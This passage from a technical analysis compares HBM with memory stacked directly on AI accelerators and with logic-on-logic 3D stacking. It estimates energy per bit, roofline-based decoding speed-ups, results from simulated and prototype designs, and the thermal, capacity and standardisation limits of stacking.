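The percentages imply that HBM uses 3.85 picojoules per bit. This baseline is probably HBM3, from 2022, because Wang and colleagues' figures give the same 77% reduction relative to HBM3. They put HBM3 at 53% of the energy per bit of GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, and their own DRAM at 12%. Other estimates for HBM differ by almost a factor of three. The table shows how much power each estimate implies for a processor reading 20 terabytes per second, slightly more than Rubin's peak.

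| Memory | Energy per bit (pJ) | Power at 20 TB/s (W) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, d-Matrix's figure | 2.4 | 384 | Competitor's estimate |
| HBM4, Ma and Patterson | 3.05 | 488 | Calculated from 40 W at 1,638 GB/s |
| HBM3E, *RPU* | 3.44 | 550 | Reported value |
| HBM, implied by Li and colleagues | 3.85 | 616 | Calculated from their percentages |
| HBM4, *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* | 6.24–6.73 | 998–1,077 | Model |
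| Hybrid-bonded DRAM | 0.66–0.88 | 106–141 | Fabricated chips |
| Raptor, connection only | 0.37 | 59 | d-Matrix's figure |

At the baseline of 3.85 picojoules per bit, moving 20 terabytes per second takes 616 watts (20 trillion bytes × 8 bits × 3.85 picojoules). At 0.77 picojoules, the middle of the range for bonded DRAM, it takes 123 watts. The difference of 493 watts is 27% of the 1,800 watts that NVIDIA assumes for a Rubin GPU. With d-Matrix's lower figure for HBM, the saving is 261 watts, or about 15%. These savings apply at full memory speed, and a program that spends most of its time on arithmetic would save less. A designer could instead use the same 616 watts to move 100 terabytes per second with bonded DRAM.

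The last row of the table needs care. According to slides from a Stanford panel, d-Matrix has demonstrated in silicon that moving a bit between the dies takes 0.35 picojoules, but this excludes the energy of reading the DRAM. The company's claim of a 13.5-fold advantage compares 0.37 picojoules with 5 for HBM, and the HBM figure appears to include energy used elsewhere on the chip. Compared with d-Matrix's own figure of 2.4 picojoules, the advantage is 6.5-fold.

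### Ways to bring memory and logic together

The smallest change to existing products is to put some computing into the HBM stack's **base die**. Memory makers used to produce this die on a DRAM process, which is poor at logic. Ahmad and colleagues report that for HBM4, Samsung makes it on a 4 nm logic process and SK hynix uses TSMC's 12 nm one. The die therefore now has room for useful circuits. Ma and Patterson estimate that computing there would cut power by a factor of two to three. Bandwidth would stay the same because the data would still travel through the same connections in the DRAM stack.

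That estimate is higher than the breakdown in *RPU* suggests, where the link to the processor is only 7% of the total. It may include energy the processor spends receiving and distributing the data. The base die also has to fit under the DRAM, so it is small and can take over only part of the processor's work.

Designers could also put arithmetic circuits inside the DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson expect this to give five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but they argue against it for language models in data centres. Programmers would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, and logic made on a DRAM process is slow and uses a lot of power.

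**Custom DRAM bonded to logic** changes the connection between memory and processor, so it can raise bandwidth as well as save energy. The Alibaba chip and Raptor are both examples. Manufacturers can also bond several DRAM layers. At the VLSI Symposium (2026), the memory company SAIMEMORY showed a stack of eight DRAM layers and one logic layer, with the silicon in each DRAM layer ground down to about 3 micrometres. TrendForce reports an estimate of about 5.3 terabytes per second for a 171-square-millimetre module, and less than 0.7 picojoules per bit. The bandwidth is over twice the standard figure for an HBM4 stack, but the module holds only 10 gigabytes.

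**Stacked SRAM** has been used in products longer than the other options, through AMD's 3D V-Cache. Its main benefit is that the processor finds more of its data in the cache and so accesses DRAM less often. d-Matrix estimates that reading SRAM on the same die uses about 0.05 picojoules per bit, a small fraction of any DRAM figure above. But an SRAM cell takes up about ten times the area of a DRAM cell, and gigabytes of SRAM leak tens of watts even when idle. A full-size die containing only SRAM would hold about 4 gigabytes at the 38.1 megabits per square millimetre that TSMC achieves on N2. That is very large for a cache, but large language models need hundreds of gigabytes or more.

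### Samsung's plan

Samsung intends to move from the first of these options towards the second. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the plan's three phases. In the first, Samsung replaces the PHY, the largest block on today's base die, with a smaller and shorter link, and moves the memory controller from the processor to the base die. This frees area on the processor for arithmetic. The second phase adds more functions to the base die, including some computing. Digital Today reports that customers will start receiving samples of custom HBM in 2027.

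In the third phase, which Samsung calls zHBM, the DRAM stack sits directly on the processor, with no interposer or PHY between them. Samsung would also spread the connections over the stack's area, so data travels a shorter distance inside the memory. If *RPU*'s breakdown is right, the shorter distance inside the memory matters more than removing the interposer.

Samsung (2026) showed a concept model of zHBM in August but gave no shipping date. It projects about eight times the performance and three times the energy efficiency of HBM5, which has not been released. Tom's Hardware calls the claims vague, and they are hard to reconcile with Samsung's Hot Chips talk. According to Digital Citizen's *Samsung zHBM Roadmap Targets 3D Stacking of HBM Directly on AI Accelerators*, Samsung projected in that talk 230% more bandwidth than HBM4E, or 3.3 times as much. HBM4E should reach about 4 terabytes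 per second per stack, which would put zHBM at around 13, while eight times HBM5's planned 6 terabytes per second would be 48. "Performance" in the August announcement may mean something other than bandwidth.

Samsung estimates a smaller power saving. In its example, four zHBM stacks with a 1,200-watt GPU save around 100 watts, about 8% of the GPU's power, while delivering more bandwidth. Part of the gap between this 8% and the 27% calculated earlier must come from the extra bandwidth, which uses up some of the saving. Digital Citizen mentions a target of 0.5 picojoules per bit for the connection.

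### What limits the gain

More connections help only if the DRAM can supply data fast enough to use them. To read a cell, a bank must open a whole row by connecting the row's capacitors to long wires, amplifying the faint signals and restoring the charge. *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one full cycle takes 21.3 nanoseconds in current DRAM. A bank can therefore open at most 47 million rows per second, however close the processor is. Designers can get more data out by using more banks or reading more of each open row, but both require extra circuitry on the DRAM die.

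In simulations by Long and colleagues, eight HBM4 stacks at the edge of a die deliver 14.9 terabytes per second, limited by the memory arrays rather than the edge. Putting memory on top of the processor is faster than putting it beside the processor only if the connections are dense enough. Long and colleagues propose standing DRAM dies upright on the processor, so that each die connects through its bottom edge. With the contacts that manufacturers have demonstrated so far, this design would deliver only 2.6 terabytes per second, less than a third of what the researchers calculate for present-day HBM beside the processor. With the much finer contacts they project, it would deliver 45.2 terabytes per second.

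The memory arrays also limit how much energy stacking can save. Opening a row takes the same energy however short the wires to the processor are, and the energy per bit rises if a program uses only a little of each row. Better arrays would reduce the energy needed for each access. Lee and colleagues simulate a DRAM with many layers of cells that takes 10.5 nanoseconds per cycle and needs 60% less energy to read and write. Heat increases energy use because hot DRAM needs more frequent refreshing.

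Capacity may be a harder problem. A DRAM layer on a processor can't be larger than the processor, and fast DRAM stores less per square millimetre because it needs more supporting circuitry. The Alibaba chip stores 64 megabits per square millimetre, while Ahmad and colleagues give 447 for recent low-power DRAM. The low-power DRAM is far slower, but it is also made with a much newer process. On a full-size die, these densities would give about 7 and 48 gigabytes per layer.

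Raptor has 32 gigabytes per card, half the maximum for a single HBM4 stack. d-Matrix proposes 72 cards to run Kimi K3, a large language model from China, with room for a million tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word). Together the cards would hold 2.3 terabytes, as much as eight processors with eight 36-gigabyte HBM stacks each. Besides its parameters, the model has to store intermediate results for every token it has read so far. d-Matrix calculates that these results alone could take up 935 gigabytes for 64 users with a million tokens each. More DRAM layers would add capacity but make the processor harder to cool.

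Stacked DRAM has no common interface, which is a commercial obstacle more than a physical one. HBM follows a published standard, so a processor designer can buy it from several suppliers. In stacked DRAM, the pads on the two dies have to line up, and the Alibaba chip's logic die had to be exactly as large as its DRAM die, so a new processor layout may need a new memory die. AP Memory, which sells DRAM for stacking, uses its own protocol, which customers build into their processors. Ma and Patterson think the industry may need a standard for such connections. Until it has one, a company that stacks DRAM on its processor ties itself closely to one memory supplier and gives up much of the price advantage of a mass-produced part.

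## How much faster would language models run on processors with stacked memory?

Faster memory speeds up a program only while the processor is waiting for data. A processor running a language model may spend nearly all of its time waiting or almost none, depending on how many users it serves at once and whether the model is reading or writing. Engineers estimate the effect with the **roofline model**, which gives a processor two speed limits and applies the lower one:

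speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. NVIDIA's GB200 can do 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 8 terabytes per second, so a program must do 625 operations per byte to reach the processor's peak speed. With more bandwidth, a program below that intensity speeds up proportionally until it reaches the arithmetic limit, while a program above it gains nothing. A processor with the same arithmetic units and 30 terabytes per second of stacked memory bandwidth would reach its peak at 167 operations per byte. This example uses 30 because the simulated data-centre designs discussed below range from 13 to 45 terabytes per second.

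### One user, then hundreds

A language model writes its output one token at a time, in a phase that engineers call decoding. For each token, the processor has to read every parameter the model uses. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations per byte, far below 625, so the speed for a single user is simply the bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

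8,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 114 tokens per second

30,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 429 tokens per second

With the slower memory, reading the parameters takes 8.75 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.028 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so memory with 3.75 times the bandwidth makes the model run 3.75 times as fast.

Companies usually group requests from several users into a batch, so that the processor reads each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every user. With N users and 8-bit parameters, the intensity rises to 2N operations per byte. It reaches the GB200's threshold of 625 with about 313 users, and the stacked-memory processor's threshold of 167 with about 83. Above these batch sizes, reading the parameters faster no longer speeds up the model.

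Stacked memory still helps with the key-value (KV) cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for every token it has read or written. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache data read per user. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs about 164 kilobytes of cache per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 gigabytes for a history of 8,000 tokens. Attention, the step that uses the cache, does about 16 operations per byte in this model, regardless of the number of users.

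The table applies these figures to the GB200's arithmetic rate. The last column adds the time for reading each user's cache.

| Users in the batch | Tokens/s at 8 TB/s | Tokens/s at 30 TB/s | Gain, parameters only | Gain with 8,000-token histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 429 | 3.75× | 3.75× |
| 64 | 7,300 | 27,400 | 3.75× | 3.75× |
| 256 | 29,300 | 35,700 | 1.2× | 2.8× |
| 512 | 35,700 | 35,700 | 1.0× | 2.7× |

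Stacked memory makes large batches run much faster when the requests are long, but not at all when they are short. But serving 256 users with 8,000-token histories takes about 406 gigabytes of memory, which is more than eight 36-gigabyte HBM stacks can hold and several times the capacity of most stacked designs.

Many recent models also stay limited by memory because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *NOVA* (Jung, Min and Kim, 2026) gives the example of Nemotron3-Nano, an NVIDIA model that uses 6 of its 128 experts for each token. In a batch of 64 users, each expert receives three tokens on average (64 × 6 ÷ 128), or three operations per byte at 16 bits. An older model, Mixtral 8×7B, uses two of its eight experts and reaches about 20.

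Faster memory would help less during prefill, the phase in which the processor handles all the tokens of the prompt together. An 8,000-token prompt requires 16,000 operations per byte of parameters, 25 times the GB200's crossover point. The arithmetic takes 224 milliseconds, while reading the parameters takes less than 9 and can happen at the same time. Ma and Patterson compare prefill to training, which also processes many tokens at once. Training does even more arithmetic per parameter because it also computes how to adjust each one. Faster memory would speed up some parts of training, such as the adjustment itself, but not the large matrix multiplications.

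### Time lost between processors

The table assumes that one processor holds the whole model. Large models need several processors, which must exchange results before they can continue. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Kozyrakis, 2025), an NVIDIA study of the limits on decoding speed, concludes that each exchange must add only about a microsecond of delay. If it takes much longer, the extra bandwidth is wasted.

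The usual way of splitting a model across processors requires two data exchanges per layer, so Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, needs 160 exchanges per token. On eight processors, reading the parameters takes 1.09 milliseconds if each processor has 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 0.29 milliseconds if each has 30. If each exchange takes one microsecond, the faster memory cuts the total time per token from 1.25 to 0.45 milliseconds, making the model 2.8 times as fast. If each exchange takes ten microseconds, the total falls from 2.69 to 1.89 milliseconds, making the model only 1.4 times as fast. Kozyrakis expects hardware to reach more than 2,000 tokens per second for each user without much trouble, but thinks 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

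*FLINT* (2026), a proposal to add stacked flash memory to accelerators, gives figures for larger models. On the smallest HBM-only systems that can hold each model with 128,000 tokens of context, communication and synchronisation take up 52 to 85% of the time per token with one to four users. If that time stayed the same, making the memory 3.75 times as fast would speed up decoding by only 1.1 to 1.5 times. The real gain would be somewhat higher, because much of the waiting is for whichever processor holds the most popular experts, and faster memory would let it finish sooner.

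Stacked memory's low capacity makes this problem worse. Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, takes up 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Four H200s can hold it, but it would need at least six processors with 80 gigabytes of stacked DRAM each, and six would leave almost no room for the KV cache.

### What the simulations found

Several research groups have simulated complete accelerators with stacked memory. *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched millions of designs that place DRAM layers on a data-centre processor. Li and colleagues used a simulator called ATLAS to design a similar chip with fewer arithmetic units. *LaMoSys3.5D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put nine smaller stacks side by side in one system, five for prefill and four for decoding.

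*Stratum* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is designed for mixture-of-experts models and uses a type of DRAM with many layers of cells on a single die. Nobody mass-produces this DRAM yet, so the figures below come from Li and colleagues, who simulated the design with their own DRAM model. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (Jia, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is designed for small devices. It stacks a DRAM die, a die on an old process for interfaces and simple operations, and a die on a newer process for arithmetic. The last row of the table shows the upright DRAM that Long and colleagues proposed, with the finer contacts they project.

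| Design | Stacked memory | Baseline | Workload | Decoding speed-up | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 13.1 TB/s, 64 GB | H200 scaled to 7 nm: 4.8 TB/s, 141 GB | 70 billion parameters and up; 1,024 tokens in and out | Up to 2.79× (batch of 1); 1.30–1.48× (batch of 1,024) | No comparison with the GPU |
| Li and colleagues | 16 TB/s, 80 GB | H200 | 66–235 billion parameters; 16 or 64 users | 2.53× | 6.66× as efficient |
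| Pan and colleagues, simulated by Li and colleagues | About 32 TB/s | H200 | Same | About 2.3× | About 3.9× as efficient |
| Wang and colleagues | 26.2 TB/s, 64 GB per decoding stack | 24 A100s, about 2 TB/s each | 13–70 billion parameters; 1–4 requests per second | Tokens arrive 17× as fast; total throughput 1.03× | 1.6× throughput per watt |
| Jia and colleagues | One stack for small devices | Small GPU, 0.03 TB/s | 7–8 billion parameters; 1–32 users | 4.95×, attention only | No comparison with the GPU |
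| Long and colleagues | 45.2 TB/s, 393 GB | Same processor with HBM: 14.9 TB/s, 256 GB | 8–70 billion parameters; 12 ms per token | 2.1–2.4× | 13–18% less per token |

These results are all simulated. Every group also simulated temperature, and all except Jia and colleagues accounted for whether the model fits in memory, at least for their own designs.

### Why the gains differ

Mo and colleagues compared a stacked design with a scaled H200, using the same process node and total logic area (25,600 square millimetres) for both. The stacked design has 2.7 times the bandwidth, but 27% less arithmetic throughput and less than half the memory capacity. Its best speed-up for a single request is 2.79 times, close to the ratio of the bandwidths, as the roofline model predicts for a program limited by memory bandwidth. With 1,024 requests, most of the advantage disappears. Prefill runs at about the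 same speed on both.

A designer can recover some of the lost gain by changing the number of DRAM layers from Mo and colleagues' default of four. Tuning both the layers and the network between processors raises the advantage for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, from 1.30 to 1.73 times with 1,024 requests. The circuits that serve each layer take area from the arithmetic units, so the best number of layers depends on the workload. It is about nine for decoding with small batches, six or seven for decoding with large batches, and two for large-batch prefill.

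More than nine layers reduce the bandwidth that programs can actually use. Data takes time to arrive, so a processor must request it in advance and keep space for everything on its way:

buffer space needed = bandwidth × delay

Sustaining 30 terabytes per second with a delay of 100 nanoseconds requires keeping 3 megabytes in transit at all times. If the buffers are too small to hold that much data, the extra connections sit idle. In Mo and colleagues' model, a twelve-layer stack delivers 40% less usable bandwidth than a nine-layer one.

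Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their chip has about a quarter of the H200's 16-bit arithmetic rate and 3.3 times its bandwidth, and it decodes 2.53 times as fast on average. When they doubled its bandwidth to 32 terabytes per second, dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) ran more slowly because the memory controllers took up area and the heat forced a further cut in arithmetic. Li and colleagues also tested Pan and colleagues' design, which has about 32 terabytes per second of bandwidth. It was up to 1.39 times as fast as Li and colleagues' design on mixture-of-experts models with 16 users, but Li and colleagues' design was up to 1.42 times as fast on dense models. These two figures deserve some caution because Li and colleagues were testing a competitor's design on a DRAM it was not made for.

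The 17-fold gain that Wang and colleagues report depends heavily on their use of the A100 as the baseline. The A100 dates from 2020 and has about a thirteenth of the memory bandwidth of one of their decoding stacks. The same stack has only 1.2 times the bandwidth that NVIDIA's datasheet lists for a Rubin GPU, or 1.4 times the lower figure on NVIDIA's product page. Their system also takes about twice as long as the A100s to produce the first token, because it has fewer arithmetic units for prefill.

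Total throughput hardly changed, at 3,466 tokens per second against 3,370. This may be a poor measure of capacity, because both systems received the same one, two or four requests per second and would finish about the same amount of work as long as they kept up. The nine stacks achieved this throughput with about 5,100 square millimetres of logic, compared with 19,800 for 24 A100s, which is arguably more impressive than the 17-fold gain in speed.

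Jia and colleagues' figure covers only attention, and their baseline GPU has 30.7 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, about 1/260 of the GB200's. Attention is a small part of the work in their tests. LLaMA3-8B, which they tested, has about 16 gigabytes of parameters at 16 bits, and the cache for a 1,024-token history adds only 134 megabytes per user. With 32 users, the caches account for about a fifth of the data read. Their average attention speed-up for this model is 7 times, which would make the whole model only about 1.2 times as fast if reading the parameters took as long as before.

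The energy figures differ even more than the speed-ups. Li and colleagues compare a chip that draws at most 242 watts with an H200 rated at 700. Multiplying the ratio of those power figures by the speed-up gives 7.3, close to the 6.66-fold energy saving they report, so most of the saving probably comes from the chip's lower power. Long and colleagues kept the processor and its power the same and changed only the memory. Their design uses 13 to 18% less energy per token, mostly because the processor finishes sooner. Much of the larger saving therefore seems to come from leaving out arithmetic units that decoding doesn't need, and a designer could do that with HBM too.

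Long and colleagues also show that a threefold gain in bandwidth gives users a smaller gain in performance. At 12 milliseconds per token, a system with HBM beside the processor can serve Llama 3.1 70B to 24 users, while one with upright DRAM can serve 56. Each step includes about 2 milliseconds of work on the host computer, which faster memory can't shorten, and with more than 16 users the arithmetic on the parameters becomes the bottleneck. At a fixed batch size, the speed-up is only 1.06 to 1.89 times.

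Two of the paper's other results favour the sceptics. HBM keeps improving, and if it ran at 12 gigabits per second per connection instead of 8, upright DRAM's advantage would fall to between 1.4 and 1.7 times. Samsung's 13-gigabit stack already exceeds that speed. Two ordinary packages with HBM would draw about as much power at full bandwidth as one with upright DRAM. Assuming no overhead for communication between the two HBM packages, the single package would serve 1.2 times as many users as the pair on the smallest model, the same number on the middle one and 0.9 times as many on the largest.

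### What has run on silicon

Li and colleagues' estimate is the most closely tied to real hardware. Their industrial partners supplied a test chip with four DRAM dies of 800 square millimetres on a 7 nm logic die and the same memory bandwidth as the simulated design, 16 terabytes per second. They compared the simulator with the chip on 2,304 patterns of memory access and 712 computing and communication tasks. The largest error was 8.57% overall and 6.37% for complete runs of a model. The test chip supports the estimate of how fast one stacked processor runs, but the comparison with eight H200s is still a simulation. That comparison also uses the same batch sizes for both systems, although the H200s have 1.8 times the memory and could serve more users at once.

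For the other designs, the evidence from hardware is less direct. Mo and colleagues checked their model against an emulation of their own stacked chip, with an error below 5%, and against eight NVIDIA B200s running language models, with an average error of 12.9%. The larger error matters much more for a 1.30-fold gain than for a 2.79-fold one. Wang and colleagues calibrated their DRAM model on chips they had manufactured. Li and colleagues also cite a chip for small devices that Cao and colleagues presented at a circuits conference in 2026, which has two DRAM dies on one logic die.

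d-Matrix gives a memory bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second for its Raptor card. At that rate, three 32-gigabyte cards could together read a 70-gigabyte model at most about 4,300 times per second, and communication between the cards would lower that number.

### Which workloads gain most

The three workloads that Wang and colleagues used differ mainly in the lengths of their inputs and outputs. The table applies their average lengths to the earlier example, in which a 70-billion-parameter model serves one user and memory bandwidth rises from 8 to 30 terabytes per second. It leaves out the KV cache and any time lost to communication between processors.

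| Workload | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time at 8 TB/s | Time at 30 TB/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,473 | 1,293 | 11.4 s | 3.1 s | 3.7× |
| Code completion | 2,071 | 25 | 0.28 s | 0.12 s | 2.4× |
| Questions about long documents | 7,108 | 5 | 0.24 s | 0.21 s | 1.15× |

Reasoning models and agents that generate thousands of tokens for a few users at a time would gain the most, especially if their users pay for speed. Large batches with long histories would also gain, provided the stack can hold their caches. Large batches of short requests would gain much less, and prefill and training would barely gain.

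A company can use different processors for different tasks. Li and colleagues describe running prefill and decoding on separate machines as standard practice, so a company could buy processors with stacked memory for decoding and keep ordinary accelerators for the rest. Mo and colleagues would also divide the work by batch size, using deep stacks for small-batch decoding and few or no DRAM layers for large-batch prefill. Either way, stacking would speed up only part of a company's computing.

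## Can stacking logic on logic replace smaller transistors?

Stacked memory does little for work that already keeps the arithmetic units busy, such as prefill and most of training. To speed up that work, a processor needs more transistors or transistors that use less energy, and shrinking transistors used to provide both. Stacking one computing die on another provides more transistors. Supporters think stacking can replace much of what shrinking no longer delivers, especially if the vertical wiring also gets denser.

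### The trillion-transistor GPU

*How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* (Liu and Wong, 2024) makes the best-known case for 3D integration. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, and H.-S. Philip Wong, its chief scientist, argued that within a decade AI would need a GPU with a trillion transistors, about ten times as many as a typical GPU had at the time. The reticle limit keeps a single die well below that number, so designers have to combine dies, side by side or in stacks. According to Wallstreetcn's *One trillion transistors GPU is coming* (2024), a translation of the article, Liu and Wong saw no reason why vertical connections could not become at least ten times denser.

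Putting a trillion transistors in one package now looks fairly easy without stacking logic. NVIDIA's Rubin already has 336 billion on two side-by-side dies. Six such dies would pass a trillion, and the package TSMC plans for 2028 has room for about ten. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Three-Way Race To 3D-ICs*, Sassine Ghazi, who runs the design-software company Synopsys, calls 3D chips the only way to reach hundreds of billions of transistors and then trillions, but Rubin has already reached hundreds of billions without stacked logic.

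Liu and Wong's forecast for efficiency is harder to meet. Their measure, which combines speed with energy efficiency, has tripled about every two years for 15 years. If speed and energy efficiency improve equally, each grows about 32% a year, close to the long-run rate of 29% for performance per watt. Liu and Wong expect the trend to continue, but they credit new materials, transistors, lithography and circuit designs as well as stacking. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Plans to Put a Trillion Transistors on a Single Package* reports that TSMC likewise believes packages and transistors must both get denser.

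### A shrink and a second tier compared

A company with a chip on TSMC's N2 process could move the design to A14, due in 2028, or stay on N2 and add a second tier of the same size. The table compares the two options at an unchanged clock speed. The A14 column uses TSMC's stated gains, and the second-tier column uses geometry and an estimate of wiring energy, which is explained below.

| | Shrink from N2 to A14 | Second tier on N2 |
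|---|---|---|
| Transistors per footprint | About 1.2× | Up to 2× |
| Cost per transistor | Falls only if a wafer costs less than 1.2 times as much | About the same, plus the cost of bonding and spoiled stacks |
| Energy per operation | Up to 30% less | 0–15% less, all from shorter wires |
| Wire length | About 9% shorter | Up to 29% shorter if designers fold each circuit over both tiers |
| Power density | Up to 16% lower | 70–100% higher |
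| Work per watt | Up to 1.4× | 1.0–1.2× |

Adding a second tier of logic increases transistor count much more than shrinking the transistors does, but it is worse on nearly every measure of energy use. A second layer of identical transistors has the same capacitance and needs the same voltage, so it uses as much energy per operation as the first. The chip does twice the work but draws close to twice the power through the same footprint.

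Designers can recover some energy by running more transistors more slowly, because slower transistors can run at a lower voltage. As an illustration, take a chip with a supply of 0.75 volts, and assume its speed is proportional to the voltage above a threshold of 0.35. With twice the transistors and the same total power, the supply can drop to about 0.63 volts:

2 × (0.63 ÷ 0.75)² × (0.28 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 1

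Each transistor then runs at about 70% of its old speed, so the chip does 1.4 times as much work and uses 29% less energy per operation. That roughly matches the energy saving from one node step, but it takes twice as much silicon. The calculation leaves out leakage, which would double with the number of transistors and reduce the gain.

The calculation also applies to two dies placed side by side. They could run at the same lower voltage, and each would have its own part of the heat sink. The case for stacking therefore depends on saving space and shortening wires.

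### What shorter wires are worth

Folding a square circuit over two tiers shrinks each side by a factor of √2, which makes the wires about 29% shorter on average and cuts their energy by the same percentage. The delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length, so folding halves the delay. Long wires usually contain repeaters, small amplifiers that make the delay proportional to length, so their delay falls by only 29%.

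How much energy folding saves across a whole chip depends on the share that goes into wires. Magen and colleagues found in 2004 that wiring accounted for just over half of the switching power in a 130 nm microprocessor. At that share, folding saves about 15% of the switching energy (0.5 × 29%). The estimate is old and does not come from an AI accelerator, so the share may well be higher today. But even if wires used all the energy, folding would save 29%, no more than a single node step does.

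Folding also requires designers to split every circuit between the tiers. Stacking two finished dies shortens only the links between them and leaves the wires inside each die unchanged. Those links can then use very little energy. Mick Posner of Cadence, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that sending a bit through a TSV takes 0.003 picojoules. At the 0.2 picojoules per millimetre given earlier for wires on a DRAM die, the same energy would send a bit through 15 micrometres of ordinary wire. Sending a bit between the centres of two full-size dies side by side, a distance of at least 26 millimetres, would take about 5.2 picojoules.

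The long trip uses about 83 picojoules for a 16-bit number. If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, it uses about 0.45 picojoules per 16-bit operation at its peak, so one trip uses as much energy as about 185 operations. Accelerator designers already work hard to avoid such trips, for example by reusing each number many times near where it arrives. Stacking would therefore save little on large matrix multiplications and more on programs whose parts constantly exchange data.

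### N3XT and the thousandfold claim

Researchers in N3XT, a programme led by Subhasish Mitra at Stanford that also includes Wong, claim a much larger improvement. *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing* (Sabry Aly, Gao and colleagues, 2015) puts it at 1,000-fold. The N3XT design interleaves thin layers of logic and memory and connects them using monolithic 3D.

The programme measures the gain as an energy-delay product, the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. A task that runs 32 times as fast on 1/32 of the energy scores about 1,000. In one of the group's simulations, a small language model with one user ran 32 times as fast and used 1/62 of the energy, for a combined gain of 1,971. An image classifier that handled 16 pictures at a time gained only 30-fold. The gains depend heavily on how close together the vertical connections are:

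| Distance between connections | Language model | Image classifier | Nearest real technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 8.7× | 5.7× | TSMC's 6 µm hybrid bonds, in production |
| 1 µm | 102× | 23× | Hybrid bonds for single dies, in research |
| 0.1 µm | 1,971× | 30× | Monolithic 3D, in research |

Mitra's *N3XT 3D MOSAIC* reports a similar spread for a wider set of programs, with a 6-fold gain from TSV connections and a 100- to 600-fold gain from monolithic ones.

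These results provide little evidence about stacking logic on logic, because the simulated chips have only one tier of arithmetic circuits. That tier sits next to the heat sink, and the layers above it hold memory and its control circuits. The comparison chip also fetches data from ordinary DRAM at 15 picojoules per bit, several times what HBM needs. Placing HBM beside the processor is enough to improve the score by up to three times.

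Part of the simulated N3XT chip's gain comes from its carbon nanotube transistors rather than from stacking. They run at three times the clock speed of silicon transistors and use a third of the energy per operation. With silicon in the arithmetic tier, the image classifier's gain falls from 30-fold to 9-fold. The language model's gain depends even more on the transistors in the upper layers. It drops from 1,971-fold to 202-fold if they are only as good as silicon, and to 2-fold if they are ten times slower and use ten times the energy.

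In December 2025 the programme reached a commercial factory, where SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, built monolithic 3D circuits that combine silicon, nanotube transistors and a non-volatile memory called resistive RAM. According to the abstract in Carnegie Mellon University's *Scalable Connectivity for Ising Machines* (2025), these circuits have four times the read bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat design with the same footprint and kind of memory. Stanford University (2025) puts the gain at roughly tenfold, counting simulations as well as hardware tests. The chip is good evidence that a factory can make such circuits, but SkyWater used 90 and 130 nm processes, some two decades behind the leading edge, so it is weak evidence of how they would compare with Rubin.

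### What manufacturers stack today

AMD's MI300 is the main accelerator family with compute dies on top of other active dies. In the MI300A, nine 5 nm compute dies sit on four 6 nm base dies, according to Wallstreetcn. The base dies handle cache and communication and sit on a silicon interposer beside the HBM. The compute dies include both CPU and GPU cores. The MI300X, a version for AI, has eight GPU dies instead. Liu and Wong count about 150 billion transistors in the MI300A, fewer than Rubin has on each of its two dies.

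This layout puts the hottest circuits on top, next to the heat sink, and moves the circuits that no longer shrink onto a cheaper process. In WikiChip Fuse's example of a ten-billion-transistor chip on N3, SRAM fills 12.6 of 44 square millimetres. Moving all of it to a die underneath would make room for 1.4 times as much logic on the top die, an increase similar to that from two of TSMC's recent node steps. The real gain would be smaller because some SRAM has to stay right beside the arithmetic. Designers can also get this gain only once, because the top die then has no more cache that can be moved.

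Intel plans something similar with its future 14A process, placing compute dies on a layer of SRAM. Kevin O'Buckley, who runs Intel's manufacturing services, says this provides a lot of SRAM without taking area from arithmetic. TSMC's planned A14-on-A14 stacks would go further, with two full tiers of logic. An earlier Samsung roadmap showed a 2 nm die on a 4 nm one, followed from 2027 by a 1.4 nm die on a 2 nm one. These mixed pairs hold fewer transistors than two dies on the newer process but cost less.

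Manufacturers had logic-on-logic stacking on their roadmaps for more than a decade before they pursued it seriously. Semiconductor Engineering gives heat as the most common reason for the delay. The lower tier's heat has to escape through the upper one. The dies also expand as they warm up, and Posner warns that this can pull a stack apart. Demand was also weak until the AI boom brought in customers who would pay for such chips.

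Supplying power is another obstacle. Large accelerators already draw well over 1,000 watts through a limited number of connections, and in a stack the current for one tier has to pass through the other. Chipmakers are starting to move the thick power lines from the front of the die to the back. The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025) explains that this leaves more room for data wires above the transistors and allows shorter, thicker power lines that waste less energy. The chip still has to get rid of the heat from the power it uses.

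Semiconductor Engineering argues that stacked chips need transistors to keep shrinking. A 30% cut in power per transistor lets a designer run 1.4 times as many transistors within the same heat limit, whether they sit in one tier or two. A better process therefore makes it possible to switch on all the extra transistors that stacking supplies.

### Silicon layers built in place

The main obstacle to monolithic 3D is temperature. Making good transistors by standard methods requires about 1,000 °C, but the wiring already on the wafer can withstand only about 400 °C. Qing Cao's group at the University of Illinois reported one solution in *Monolithic three-dimensional integration of silicon transistors* (*Nature*, May 2026).

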